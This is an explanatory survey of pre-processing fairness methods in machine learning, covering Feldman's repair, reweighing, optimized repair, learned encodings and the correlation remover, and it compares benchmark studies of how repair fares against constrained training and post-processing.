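Software introduces further approximations. The R function *disparate impact remover* uses geometric repair and sorts each group's values into at most 101 bins. According to its documentation, even λ = 0 usually changes the data slightly. Feldman and colleagues also used bins in their experiments, because groups of different sizes don't have matching ranks. They created as many bins as the smallest group had members. With 100 women and 900 men, each bin would contain nine men, represented by their median value.

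### Limits of repairing one feature at a time

Feldman and colleagues prove that full repair hides S when there is a single feature. When there are several, they repair each one separately, and combinations of features can still reveal S. Suppose half of the unprivileged applicants have high income and high savings, and the other half have low income and low savings. Half of the privileged applicants have high income and low savings, and the other half have low income and high savings. Each feature has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing. But the two features together still reveal each applicant's group.

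The repair also requires values with a natural order. Feldman and colleagues converted ordered categorical features to numbers and removed unordered ones, such as occupation and marital status in the Adult dataset. Some of the accuracy a model loses when trained on their repaired data may therefore come from the missing features rather than from changes to the remaining ones.

To repair for sex and race together, an engineer can rank people within each combination of the two, such as non-white women. These groups are smaller, so the ranks within them are less reliable.

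### Reweighing and relabeling

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, leave the features alone. Their best-known method, reweighing, gives each person in the training data a weight that depends only on their group and label:

W(s, y) = Pr(S = s) · Pr(Y = y) / Pr(S = s, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of people who would have this combination if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. For the 200 loan applicants from the earlier example, the weights are:

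| Applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, qualified | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Privileged, unqualified | 60 | 1.17 | 70 |
| Unprivileged, qualified | 20 | 1.50 | 30 |
| Unprivileged, unqualified | 80 | 0.88 | 70 |

After weighting, 30% of each group has a favourable label. These are the weights that the reductions algorithm can also reach.

Kamiran and Calders describe reweighing as parameter-free, so the original has no equivalent of λ. An easy way to add one would be to move each weight only part of the way from 1 to its full value. Going halfway in the loan example would leave weighted label rates of 35% and 25%, half the original gap. This setting would control the disparity of the training labels, but the downstream model's predictions could still differ from those labels.

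For learning algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the data. They duplicate some members of groups with weights above 1 and drop some members of groups with weights below 1, until each group's size matches its weighted count. A variant called preferential sampling duplicates and drops people near the decision boundary, on the assumption that past discrimination affected borderline cases most.

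Their most intrusive method, massaging, changes labels. An ordinary classifier first scores everyone. The engineer then switches the labels of the highest-scoring unprivileged people with unfavourable labels and an equal number of the lowest-scoring privileged people with favourable ones. In the loan example, switching ten labels in each group would give 30% of each group favourable labels.

A classifier trained on balanced data can still make unbalanced predictions. When Kamiran and Calders used preferential sampling to train a decision tree on Adult, the resampled labels had no gap in acceptance rates, but the tree's predictions still had a gap of 3.3 percentage points, down from 16.5. Accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. They also noticed that the effect of massaging seemed to depend on the learner. It reduced both disparity and accuracy more for decision trees, which change a lot when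 their training data change, than for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier that is more stable.

*FairWASP* (2023) also learns weights without altering the records. It chooses weights that keep the reweighted data as close as possible to the original in Wasserstein distance, another name for the earth mover's distance. Earlier weighting methods offered no guarantee about how much they changed the overall distribution.

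### Optimized repair

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, treat repair as an optimization problem. They look for a randomized rule that replaces each person's features X and label Y with new ones, X′ and Y′. The rule should keep the overall distribution of features and labels as close as possible to the original, subject to two limits:

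- |Pr(Y′ = y | S = s) / Pr(Y′ = y | S = s′) − 1| ≤ ε, for every pair of groups and both labels
- The expected distortion of each person's record is at most c.

The engineer defines distortion by assigning a penalty to each kind of change. Without the second limit, a trivial solution would be to replace each person's record with a random draw from the whole population. That would make the labels independent of S and preserve the overall distribution, but each record would be unrelated to the person it belonged to.

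Calmon and colleagues tried the method on COMPAS data with three features (age group, number of prior offences and severity of the charge), using race and sex together as S. They set a prohibitive penalty for changing "no reoffence" to "reoffence" and for moving someone by more than one category of age or prior offences. With c = 0.25, the limit ε made a difference only between about 0.2 and 0.59, because no rule could meet a lower limit and the original data already met any higher one.

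Allowing more distortion, with c = 0.5, made an ε of 0.1 possible:

| Group | Reoffence rate, original | Reoffence rate, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| African-American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The highest remaining rate is 1.1 times the lowest, as ε = 0.1 allows. Almost all of the change comes from one group, whose labels the rule often switched to "no reoffence".

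Setting ε gives the engineer more direct control than setting λ, because ε refers to favourable and unfavourable outcomes. However, ε limits the repaired labels, and the predictions stay within the same limit only if the downstream model closely reproduces how those labels depend on the repaired features and S. The method also requires features with few categories, and enough people in each combination to estimate its frequency.

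### Learned encodings

Learned fair representations, the method that different surveys assign to different stages, comes from Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*. It replaces a person's features with a set of probabilities of belonging to each of several prototypes, which are typical profiles that the algorithm learns. The closer a person is to a prototype, the higher the probability. The algorithm minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

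L = A_z · L_z + A_x · L_x + A_y · L_y

L_z measures how much the groups' average probabilities differ across the prototypes. L_x measures how badly the prototypes reproduce the original features, and L_y measures how badly they predict the labels. The engineer balances the three terms with the weights A_z, A_x and A_y. Because of L_y, the algorithm trains a predictor of Y while it builds the encoding, which makes the method hard to categorize.

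Zemel and colleagues intended an impartial party to build the encoding and a company to then train its own classifier on it. If L_z is zero, any score that is a weighted sum of the prototype probabilities has the same average in both groups. But equal averages don't ensure equal acceptance rates. The covariance constraint has the same limitation.

### Removing linear correlation

Fairlearn includes a simpler repair called the correlation remover. For each feature, it fits a linear regression on S and subtracts the part of the feature that S predicts. With two groups, this shifts everyone in a group by the same amount, so that both groups have the same mean. A setting α, from 0 to 1, blends the result with the original data:

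Repaired data = α · filtered data + (1 − α) · original data

This resembles λ, but full filtering equalizes only the group means, not the whole distributions. In the example with six applicants, the group means are 20 and 40. Full filtering adds 10 to each unprivileged score and subtracts 10 from each privileged one, which gives 20, 30, 40 and 10, 30, 50. Both means are now 30, but the privileged scores are still more spread out. A cut-off of 32 gives a DI of 1, while a cut-off of 45 accepts only one applicant, who is privileged, and gives a DI of 0. Feldman's full repair would give a DI of 1 at either cut-off, unless nobody was accepted.

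A flexible model could use the difference in spread to infer S. Fairlearn's user guide, *Preprocessing*, recommends the method mainly for linear and closely related models because non-linear relationships with S may remain.

### Using the sensitive attribute at decision time

Most of these repairs also have to change the data of new applicants, and the change depends on their group:

| Repair | What changes | Adjustable setting | Needs S for new cases? |
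|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | Feature values | λ, the distance moved | Yes |
| Kamiran and Calders's reweighing | Weights in training | None | No |
| Calmon and colleagues | Features and labels | ε for label disparity, c for distortion | Yes |
| Zemel and colleagues | Features, replaced by an encoding | Weights of three losses | Yes |
| Fairlearn's correlation remover | Feature values | α, the share of the shift applied | Yes |

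Feldman's method repairs the test data as well as the training data because the downstream model learns its cut-off on the repaired scale. If a lender trained on fully repaired scores, chose a cut-off of 32 and then applied it to raw scores, it would accept none of the unprivileged applicants in the example and two of the three privileged ones. DI would be 0, as if no repair had taken place. MathWorks' *Bias Mitigation in Credit Scoring by Disparate Impact Removal* therefore tells users to transform the test data too.

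The same feature can mean different things in different groups. For example, economics grades may predict success at university in one community, while sporting achievement may predict it in another. Zemel and colleagues therefore measure closeness to the prototypes differently in each group, which requires S.

Transforming new cases also assumes that the groups haven't changed. In the AI Fairness 360 toolkit (AIF360), the code for Feldman's repair ranks people within the dataset the engineer supplies and doesn't store the ranks from the training data. According to a note in the code, new data undergo the same transformation only if each group's distribution is the same as before. If an unusually strong set of unprivileged applicants arrived one month, each would rank lower, and so get a lower repaired score, than they would with the same original score in an ordinary month. An applicant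 processed alone would have no meaningful rank.

Repair raises a legal difficulty because two people with identical records can receive different decisions based on their group. Two applicants in the example have a raw score of 20. Full repair changes the unprivileged applicant's score to 30 and the privileged applicant's to 15, so a cut-off of 25 accepts the first and rejects the second. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where a decision explicitly depends on membership of a protected group, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule has unequal results. A repair meant to reduce disparate impact may therefore amount to disparate treatment.

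Feldman and colleagues discuss the Supreme Court case Ricci v. DeStefano, in which an employer discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because of their disparate impact. The court found that this was disparate treatment of the majority group. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that any repair has to deal with this circularity. They don't conclude that using S is always unlawful, and suggest that a court might never consider the question if no individual had suffered an injustice. Calmon and colleagues also concede that a model that uses S may qualify as disparate treatment, even though its purpose is to reduce disparate impact. They offer a version that hides S from the classifier, but the step that transforms each new record still uses it. This version is also harder to compute, because the optimization problem is no longer convex.

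European law can forbid using group membership even when it improves predictions. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, despite male drivers' higher accident rates. They decided that a classifier should ideally not use S for its predictions, partly because its operator may be legally accountable for the decisions. Reweighing and Zafar's covariance constraint both meet this requirement, since they use S only during training.

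Kamiran and Calders also note that a rule without S has strictly less information. A test of Feldman's repair against a constrained model without access to S therefore gives the repair an extra input, which a lender may not be allowed to use.

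## Where does the claim that constrained training balances best come from?

The claim comes from a benchmark that Islam and colleagues released in January 2021 and revised in April 2022 for SIGMOD, a database conference. In the first version, constrained training was 2–5% more accurate than dataset repair. In the revised version, the two were about equally accurate, and the 2–5% gap was between them and post-processing. The revised version doesn't mention the earlier finding or explain the change.

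The claim comes from database researchers who wanted to find out where their field could contribute to fair classification. Database research on the subject has mostly been about repair, so they had no obvious reason to favour constrained training.

### The first version

Islam and colleagues tested 18 variants of 13 methods on four datasets, training a logistic regression after each repair. Besides the accuracy gap, they reported that the extent of a repair has "no direct mapping" to the accuracy lost, and they called for research on how to tune the extent. If repair lost accuracy because it changed the data more than necessary, a lower repair level might close the gap.

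This suggestion rested on little evidence about tuning. The experiments used Feldman's repair only at λ = 0.6 and λ = 1, and the results appear in charts, without values in the text. Two levels can show whether full repair reduces accuracy more than partial repair, but not whether the loss grows steadily, comes all at once near λ = 1, or levels off. So "no direct mapping" is best read as a warning that nobody can calculate the loss from λ in advance, not as evidence that λ has no consistent effect.

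### The revised version

The revised study used Adult, COMPAS (with only three features) and German Credit. It again covered 18 variants: seven repairs, eight constrained methods and three post-processing methods. Three of the repairs aim at demographic parity: Kamiran and Calders's reweighing (applied as resampling), Feldman's method at λ = 1, and Calmon's optimized repair. The other four use causal assumptions to remove the influence of S on the labels.

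When methods aimed at the same fairness measure, post-processing was on average 2–5% less accurate than methods from the other stages. Islam and colleagues attribute this to post-processing coming late in the process. They don't report a statistical test for their finding of "no significant difference" between repair and constrained training, so "significant" probably means large.

Their appendix gives averages over five folds (different divisions of the data). The table below shows accuracy and fairness for the methods aimed at demographic parity. The fairness score is DI or 1/DI, whichever is smaller, so 1 is parity and a disparity in either direction lowers the score. The "high-confidence constraint" accepts a classifier only if its worst likely violation on new data is within the limit. The methods in the last two rows appear only in the appendix.

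| Method | Stage | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | None | 0.84 / 0.27 | 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Reweighing | Repair | 0.77 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.94 | 0.72 / 0.96 |
| Feldman's repair, λ = 1 | Repair | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.82 | 0.73 / 0.93 |
| Calmon's repair | Repair | 0.75 / 0.89 | 0.64 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.99 |
| Zafar's constraint, fairness limit | Constrained | 0.76 / 0.95 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.99 |
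| Zafar's constraint, accuracy limit | Constrained | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.90 | 0.74 / 0.93 |
| High-confidence constraint | Constrained | 0.72 / 0.98 | 0.62 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.99 |
| Adversarially learned encoding | Repair | 0.79 / 0.95 | 0.58 / 0.94 | 0.74 / 0.96 |
| Reductions algorithm | Constrained | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.65 / 0.98 | 0.75 / 0.99 |

Excluding the last two rows, repair and constrained training have the same average accuracy on Adult (0.77) and on German Credit (0.74). On COMPAS, repair is more accurate, at 0.63 against 0.61. The constrained methods are closer to parity on all three datasets, with average scores of 0.89 against 0.83 on Adult, 0.96 against 0.85 on COMPAS, and 0.97 against 0.96 on German Credit. These figures fit the finding that neither stage is clearly more accurate, but they don't show that the two are equally good.

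The averages also depend heavily on which settings the researchers chose. On Adult, one form of Zafar's constraint has an accuracy of 0.76 and the other 0.82, because the more accurate form allows much more disparity. This six-point difference is larger than the gap the first version reported between the two stages. Most of the other methods ran at a single setting, so for each of these the study shows only one point on the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Islam and colleagues varied the setting of one constrained method, a general framework that they used for a different fairness condition, and found that its accuracy changed by at most 1%.

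Accuracy is also a poor measure of what these classifiers have learned. About 76% of people in Adult have the unfavourable label, so a rule that rejects everyone has an accuracy of about 0.76. Calmon's repair, the high-confidence constraint and the stricter form of Zafar's constraint are no more accurate. On COMPAS, a rule that accepts everyone has an accuracy of about 0.55, and so does the stricter form of Zafar's constraint.

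The F1 scores give a different result on Adult, where the three main repairs average 0.38, the three main constrained methods 0.51, and ordinary logistic regression 0.63. After Feldman's repair, the model identified only 21% of high earners. The form of Zafar's constraint with an accuracy limit identified 49%, although it was further from parity. On the other two datasets, the two stages have similar F1 scores, with repair slightly ahead. So constrained training may still have had an advantage on Adult that isn't visible in the accuracy figures.

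The reductions algorithm provides the best evidence for constrained training in the revised study. On all three datasets, it was closer to parity than Feldman's full repair, but only one or two points more accurate. On COMPAS, it beat every repair in the table on both measures. On Adult, however, the adversarially learned encoding was closer to parity and only one point less accurate, and on German Credit, Calmon's repair was one point more accurate at the same parity score. Islam and colleagues left the reductions algorithm out of their main comparison because another constrained method works similarly and covers more fairness conditions.

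Some of the appendix figures contradict each other. On COMPAS, the high-confidence constraint has a reported accuracy of 0.62, a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.94. About 54 of every 100 people have a favourable label, so this recall means that the model correctly accepts 51 of them. A precision of 0.54 then means that it accepts 94 people in total, 43 of them wrongly. It correctly rejects only 3 people, so its accuracy should be 0.54, not 0.62. For Zafar's constraint with an accuracy limit, the reported accuracy is 0.65, but precision and recall imply about 0.59. Averaging over folds can't explain these two discrepancies, though it might explain smaller ones, such as reweighing's accuracy of 0.61 on COMPAS, where precision and recall imply 0.66.

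If precision and recall are the correct figures, the three main constrained methods average about 0.56 on COMPAS and the three main repairs about 0.64. The constrained methods would still be closer to parity but would barely beat a rule that accepts everyone. The reductions algorithm's COMPAS figures are consistent, so its lead there doesn't depend on this problem.

### What could explain the revision

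| | January 2021 | April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Four | Three |
| Cross-validation | Three folds | Five folds |
| Levels of Feldman's repair | 0.6 and 1 | 1 |
| Causal repairs that change labels | One variant | Two variants |
| Downstream model | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, plus a separate test with five models |
| Repair against constrained training | Constrained training 2–5% more accurate | No significant difference |
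| Advice on tuning | Study how to tune the repair | Tune the downstream model to the repaired data |

Dropping λ = 0.6 probably doesn't explain why the gap disappeared. Partial repair changes the data less than full repair, so it would normally be more accurate. Removing it should have lowered the average accuracy of repair and widened the gap.

The extra causal repair changes the repairs' average accuracy too little to explain the claim. It is fairly accurate on Adult, at 81%, but leaving it out would only lower the average there from 79.0% to 78.7%. On the other two datasets, the average would also change by less than half a point. In any case, this repair aims at a causal fairness condition, so it doesn't belong in a comparison of methods that aim at demographic parity.

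The number of folds is also an unlikely cause. In a separate test, Islam and colleagues trained each method on ten random divisions of Adult and found that most results varied little. German Credit is small enough for the folds to matter more, but it is only one of the datasets.

The missing fourth dataset could have made a difference. If the original 2–5% was an average over four datasets, and the three that remain showed no gap even then, the fourth would have needed a gap of 8–20%. This is possible, but the original claim would then have depended on a single dataset.

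The test with five downstream models explains why the authors became more cautious, but it can't explain the missing gap. The main comparison in both versions used the same downstream model, logistic regression, after every repair.

Other explanations are guesses. The authors may have corrected some code, changed the settings of some methods, or grouped the methods differently when calculating the gap. Babak Salimi, whose own repair method is among those tested, joined as an author for the revised version, but nothing in the text suggests this affected the result. Without an explanation from the authors, the original 2–5% is weak evidence that constrained training has an advantage.

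The revised version also contains much less about tuning the repair. Islam and colleagues report Feldman's method only at λ = 1 because they consider the best level highly dependent on the application. Salimi's method also has a partial form, which they left out because it came with no instructions for choosing the level. We therefore can't tell from the study whether a well-chosen repair level would have matched constrained training.

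### Different models after the same repair

To test the effect of the downstream model, Islam and colleagues combined each repair with five kinds of classifier on Adult: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a neural network, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar people in the training data. The balance of correctness and fairness varied widely with the classifier, but it varied only slightly when they combined post-processing with the same five.

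Part of this variation may come from the experimental design. Islam and colleagues chose each model's settings, such as the size of the random forest, to maximize correctness without any fairness method. Those settings may not suit repaired data, in which the features have different distributions. The researchers conclude that engineers should tune each model to the data that each repair produces. Because the test used standard models without this tuning, its results may vary more than they would after careful tuning.

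An earlier course project gives figures for models that were tuned separately. In *Towards Profiling Fair Classification Approaches*, Islam and Moumoulidou trained four kinds of model on data repaired with Feldman's method and compared them with logistic regression under Zafar's constraint. They don't state the repair level. Each pair of numbers below is accuracy followed by the absolute demographic parity difference, where 0 means parity.

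| Classifier | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.85 / 0.19 | 0.65 / 0.28 |
| Repair, then logistic regression | 0.80 / 0.037 | 0.63 / 0.07 |
| Repair, then decision tree | 0.80 / 0.01 | 0.64 / 0.034 |
| Repair, then support vector machine | 0.81 / 0.06 | 0.64 / 0.08 |
| Repair, then neural network | 0.81 / 0.09 | 0.65 / 0.09 |
| Zafar's constraint | 0.80 / 0.03 | 0.57 / 0.03 |

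On Adult, the same repair gave almost the same accuracy with every model, but the remaining disparity ranged from 1 to 9 percentage points. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore miss the main effect of changing the model. The test set for COMPAS contained about 1,600 people, so differences of a few points in disparity on COMPAS could be due to chance.

With logistic regression, repair and Zafar's constraint were practically tied on Adult. On COMPAS, repair was six points more accurate, but the constraint was closer to parity. Repair followed by a decision tree nearly matched the constraint's disparity on COMPAS and was seven points more accurate. That comparison changes both the fairness method and the model, although the two models had similar accuracy without any fairness method (0.66 for the tree and 0.65 for logistic regression).

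The low accuracy of Zafar's constraint on COMPAS also doesn't generalize to all constrained training. In the 2022 appendix, the reductions algorithm reached an accuracy of 0.65 on COMPAS with near-perfect parity. The two studies cleaned the data differently, leaving 5,278 people in the course project and 7,214 in the later study, so comparing their results directly would be unreliable. But the difference between the two constraints is large enough to make any conclusion about constrained training doubtful if it is based on only one of them.

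### Running time and training data

Islam and colleagues also measured how much time each method adds to ordinary training, using up to 31,000 people and 10 features from Adult. Feldman's repair and reweighing were about as fast as post-processing or faster, and generally faster than constrained training, so running Feldman's repair at many levels would take fairly little time. Calmon's repair and the causal repairs were much slower. The running time of several repairs seemed to grow exponentially with the number of features, while that of constrained training grew more slowly.

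Most methods gave stable results with 1,000 or more training records from Adult. Reweighing was one of the few that achieved their best balance with only 100. Neither repair nor constrained training generally needed less data than the other.

### Corrupted training data

Real records contain mistakes, and some groups' records contain more of them. To simulate this, Islam and colleagues damaged the COMPAS training data in three ways. They swapped people's ages with their numbers of prior convictions; rescaled the conviction counts and added noise to the ages; or deleted values of race and the label and filled them in with a standard tool. Each kind of damage affected the records of 50% of African-Americans and 10% of everyone else.

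Accuracy fell by 5–10% for most repairs and constrained methods. Reweighing, Zafar's constraint for demographic parity and one other constrained method lost only another 2–4%, but they had already given up a lot of accuracy for fairness before the damage. Each figure is for whichever of the three kinds of damage hurt that method most.

Fairness held up much better for some conditions than for others:

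| Methods | Typical loss on the fairness measure they aim at |
|---|---|
| Repairs and constraints that aim at equal acceptance rates | Up to 5% |
| Methods that aim at equal error rates | 8–20% |
| Post-processing, with damaged race and label values | 5–10% |

Islam and colleagues suggest that errors in the records don't change the target for acceptance rates. A method can accept the wrong people and still accept both groups at equal rates. Equalized odds depends on whether the individual predictions are right. If the training records misdescribe many more people in one group, error rates that look equal during training may differ widely in the real population. This explanation is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis and didn't test it separately.

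The result doesn't show that repair is more robust than constrained training. The constrained methods that lost the most fairness, including adversarial training, aimed at equal error rates, and none of the repairs in the study did. Among methods that aim at demographic parity, both repair and constrained training usually stayed within 5% of their original fairness.

Damage to ages and convictions had little effect on post-processing, because it doesn't use those features directly. Errors in race and the label, which it does use, affected it most and lowered its accuracy by 2–5%. Islam and colleagues think that repair could perform better than constrained training in practice if methods cleaned the data and repaired them for fairness at the same time, but they didn't test any such methods.

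## What have other direct comparisons found?

Direct comparisons don't clearly show that constrained training does best, though that view is still common. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats it on the grounds that these methods optimize accuracy and fairness at the same time. Constrained training beat repair in a very large study that scored fairness by equalized odds. Repair did better in a study that ran each method without tuning it. A study that searched 21 repair levels and measured DI found no overall winner. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set up their tests.

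### A search over repair levels

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) tested Feldman's repair against three methods that change the learning algorithm. The first was Zafar's covariance constraint. The second was the prejudice remover, a logistic regression with a penalty for predictions that depend on S. The third was a method that trains a separate naive Bayes model for each group and adjusts the models until the groups' acceptance rates are close. All four methods are designed to make predictions independent of S, so DI is a suitable measure for each. Three of the researchers had helped develop Feldman's repair, so any bias would probably favour it.

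The study used Adult, German Credit, two versions of the COMPAS data, and exam results for 118 firefighters from the Ricci case. Every method received the same cleaned data and the same ten random splits, each of which put two thirds of the people in the training set. For Feldman's repair, the researchers tried every λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and trained several kinds of ordinary model on the repaired data. For Zafar's constraint, they tried ten values between 0.001 and 1.

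They automated the search once to maximize accuracy and once to maximize fairness, which finds the two ends of a method's accuracy-fairness curve. Neither search was designed to find which method is most accurate at a given level of fairness, which is what a lender that needs a DI of 0.8 would want to know.

No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on all five datasets. For sex on Adult, Friedler and colleagues thought Zafar's constraint potentially had the best balance, but its DI varied so much between splits that they considered it less desirable. They also found surprisingly large variation in fairness for other methods, and recommended that researchers always report results over several random splits. A Ricci test set contains only about 39 people, so a few decisions can change DI a lot.

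The results also depended on how the data recorded race. When the researchers replaced several racial categories with "white" and "not white", a support vector machine trained on the repaired data became consistently more accurate. The results for other models changed little. The researchers suggest that ranking people within larger groups preserves more accuracy.

*FairPrep* (2019) also points out that Friedler and colleagues tuned the fairness methods but left the ordinary models at their default settings. This could have worsened the results for repair, because a model with default settings may fit the repaired data badly. *FairPrep* couldn't reproduce the original results directly, but it found a similar amount of variation between splits with default settings.

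Data cleaning can change a ranking even more than the choice of split. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) ranked models on a bank marketing dataset after processing the data in several ways. The average correlation between two versions of the ranking was 0.75 when models were ranked by F1 score but only 0.04 when they were ranked by equalized odds, so the fairest model under one version of the data could be among the least fair under another. The fairness methods that Friedler and colleagues had tested showed the same instability.

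### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt wanted to know whether any repair or constrained method could beat post-processing on equalized odds. They combined five fairness methods with up to four kinds of ordinary model:

| Fairness method | Stage | Ordinary models | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Gradient boosting, random forest, neural network, logistic regression | 4 |
| Learned fair representations | Repair | All four | 4 |
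| Correlation remover | Repair | All four | 4 |
| Reductions algorithm | Constrained | All four | 4 |
| Reductions with grid search | Constrained | All except neural networks | 3 |
| FairGBM | Constrained | Gradient boosting | 1 |

For each of the 20 combinations, they drew 50 random sets of hyperparameters (settings such as the number of trees or the learning rate), which gave 1,000 models per experiment. They ran one experiment on each of five prediction tasks from the newer census data with four racial groups, repeated all five with only the two largest groups, and ran one more on a medical survey. In total, there were 11,000 models from 11 experiments on six datasets, which ranged in size from 49,000 to 2.3 million people.

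One comparison measured unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. Among the methods based on gradient boosting, the reductions algorithm and FairGBM had the best trade-off curves between accuracy and unfairness. Both dataset repair methods did poorly on all five census tasks. Learned fair representations reached low disparity but lost a lot of accuracy.

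### Unprocessing

These curves don't separate the quality of a model's scores from the effect of its cut-offs. Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 0.83 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.20, while a constrained model has an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. The constrained model may have learned worse scores, or its scores may be equally good and it may have lost accuracy only because its cut-offs narrow the gap.

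Cruz and Hardt separate the two with a procedure they call unprocessing, which roughly reverses post-processing. The full comparison has five steps:

1. Train all the models, with and without fairness methods, and keep their scores.
2. On separate validation data, choose a cut-off for each group that makes each model as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This is unprocessing.
3. Select the one model that is now the most accurate.
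4. Choose new cut-offs for this model that maximize accuracy while keeping the equalized-odds gap within a slack r. Repeat this for many values of r, in steps of 0.01.
5. On test data, compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models.

In the example, unprocessing might raise the constrained model to an accuracy of 0.82 and a gap of 0.19. The ordinary model is still more accurate, so its scores are better. If post-processing then brings the ordinary model to an accuracy of 0.81 at a gap of 0.05, it beats the constrained model at the same level of fairness.

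Unprocessing changes ordinary models very little, because ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated within each group. Calibration means that, for example, about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 have a favourable label. If that holds in every group and both kinds of error count equally, a cut-off of 0.5 is the most accurate for every group. Constrained models change much more. On the census income task, models from the reductions algorithm and FairGBM had about the same accuracy and disparity as ordinary models after unprocessing, so their underlying scores were largely interchangeable with those of ordinary models.

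The fourth step requires some care because most post-processing software only enforces exact equality. Each cut-off gives a group one false positive rate and one true positive rate. Choosing randomly between two cut-offs can give any point on the straight line between their rates. A linear program (an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear limits) finds the most accurate combination of these points in which no two groups differ by more than r on either rate. Exact equality can force the classifier to make some decisions at random. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, allowing a difference of 0.05 was enough to avoid this.

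Cruz and Hardt found that, on every dataset, the curve from post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat all the other models, within 95% confidence intervals. This seems to contradict Islam and colleagues, who found post-processing 2–5% less accurate than the other two stages. The results probably differ because post-processing usually enforces exact equality, while repair and constrained training leave some disparity. Cruz and Hardt allowed every method the same amount of disparity.

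Post-processing was also much faster. Solving the linear program usually took a few seconds, while the reductions algorithm took at least ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. Some models trained with fairness methods were more accurate on test data than any ordinary gradient boosting model, and Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may be one reason.

### What the result implies about repair

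Cruz and Hardt tested neither Feldman's method nor reweighing, so the poor results they found for repair don't transfer directly to either. The two repairs they did test were also at a disadvantage, because the test measured equalized odds. The constrained methods were designed for that measure, while learned fair representations is designed for demographic parity and the correlation remover only removes linear relationships with S.

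In the earlier loan example, the rule that reached a DI of 1 by accepting 20 more unprivileged applicants had an equalized-odds gap of 0.25. This rule does what a parity repair is meant to do, but Cruz and Hardt's measure would rank it below a perfect classifier with a DI of 0.5.

The published curves for each fairness method use gradient boosting, which was a poor match for the correlation remover because Fairlearn recommends it mainly for linear models. Logistic regression might have suited the correlation remover better, but no models based on logistic regression reached the region of high accuracy and low disparity.

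Repair did better on two of the five census tasks, predicting commuting time and employment, where the most accurate model after unprocessing was gradient boosting trained on data from the correlation remover. On a third task, the most accurate model came from the grid-search version of reductions, and on the other two it was an ordinary model. So the correlation remover didn't necessarily destroy useful information. The differences between the top models may be tiny, and the repair in the winning models may have been mild. But the result suggests that repair did badly in this study at least partly because it didn't produce the right cut-offs for equalized odds.

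The experiments with two groups do little to distinguish good fairness methods from bad ones, because most of the tasks had little disparity to remove. On four of the five census tasks, even the most accurate model had a gap below 0.10, and on two of those the gap was below 0.01. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 with four groups, compared with 0.16 with two.

The medical survey is the smallest of the six datasets, and its results are the least certain. Cruz and Hardt suggest that models trained on less data may produce scores further from the best possible ones, which would weaken the case for post-processing. They tested only tabular data, not images or text.

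### Seventeen methods without tuning

Software engineers have also run broad comparisons, treating unfairness as a kind of software defect. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared 17 methods on eight tasks, each combining a dataset with one sensitive attribute, such as the Adult dataset with sex. For each task they used seven kinds of model, including four neural networks, and repeated every run 50 times with new random splits of the data.

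The table below gives each method's average rank among the 17 (lower is better) for accuracy and for demographic parity difference. The last column shows how often the method had the best trade-off across many combinations of task, model and measure. Methods can tie for best, so the shares for all 17 add up to more than 100%.

| Method | Stage | Accuracy rank | Parity rank | Best trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
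| Feldman's repair | Repair | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Reweighing | Repair | 4 | 5 | 13% |
| Calmon's repair | Repair | 10 | 9 | 20% |
| Learned fair representations | Repair | 14 | 2 | 10% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Constrained | 5 | 10 | 16% |
| Prejudice remover | Constrained | 7 | 6 | 18% |
| Meta fair classifier, aimed at DI | Constrained | 13 | 7 | 17% |
| Meta fair classifier, aimed at false discovery rates | Constrained | 14 | 10 | 8% |

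Reweighing has a better average rank than every constrained method on both accuracy and parity. Feldman's repair beats adversarial debiasing on both. This is the strongest result in favour of repair among these comparisons, but the set of constrained methods was weak because it included neither the reductions algorithm nor Zafar's constraint, which did well in other studies. Chen and colleagues also used default settings for the logistic regression, support vector machine and random forest, and reported each repair at only one setting.

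Fairway, a method that combines two stages, achieved the best trade-off in 30% of cases, more than any other method. It removes training records with ambiguous labels, then searches for a model that does well on both performance and fairness. Its narrow lead over Feldman's repair suggests that no single stage dominates.

Chen and colleagues scored the trade-offs against a baseline called Fairea, which takes an ordinary model's predictions and replaces between 10% and 100% of them, chosen at random, with the most common label. This makes the groups more equal and the model less accurate. A fairness method has a good trade-off if it beats this baseline. Reweighing had a good trade-off in 50% of cases, improved both performance and fairness in another 27%, and made both worse in 12%. Across all 17 methods, both got worse in an average of 25% of cases.

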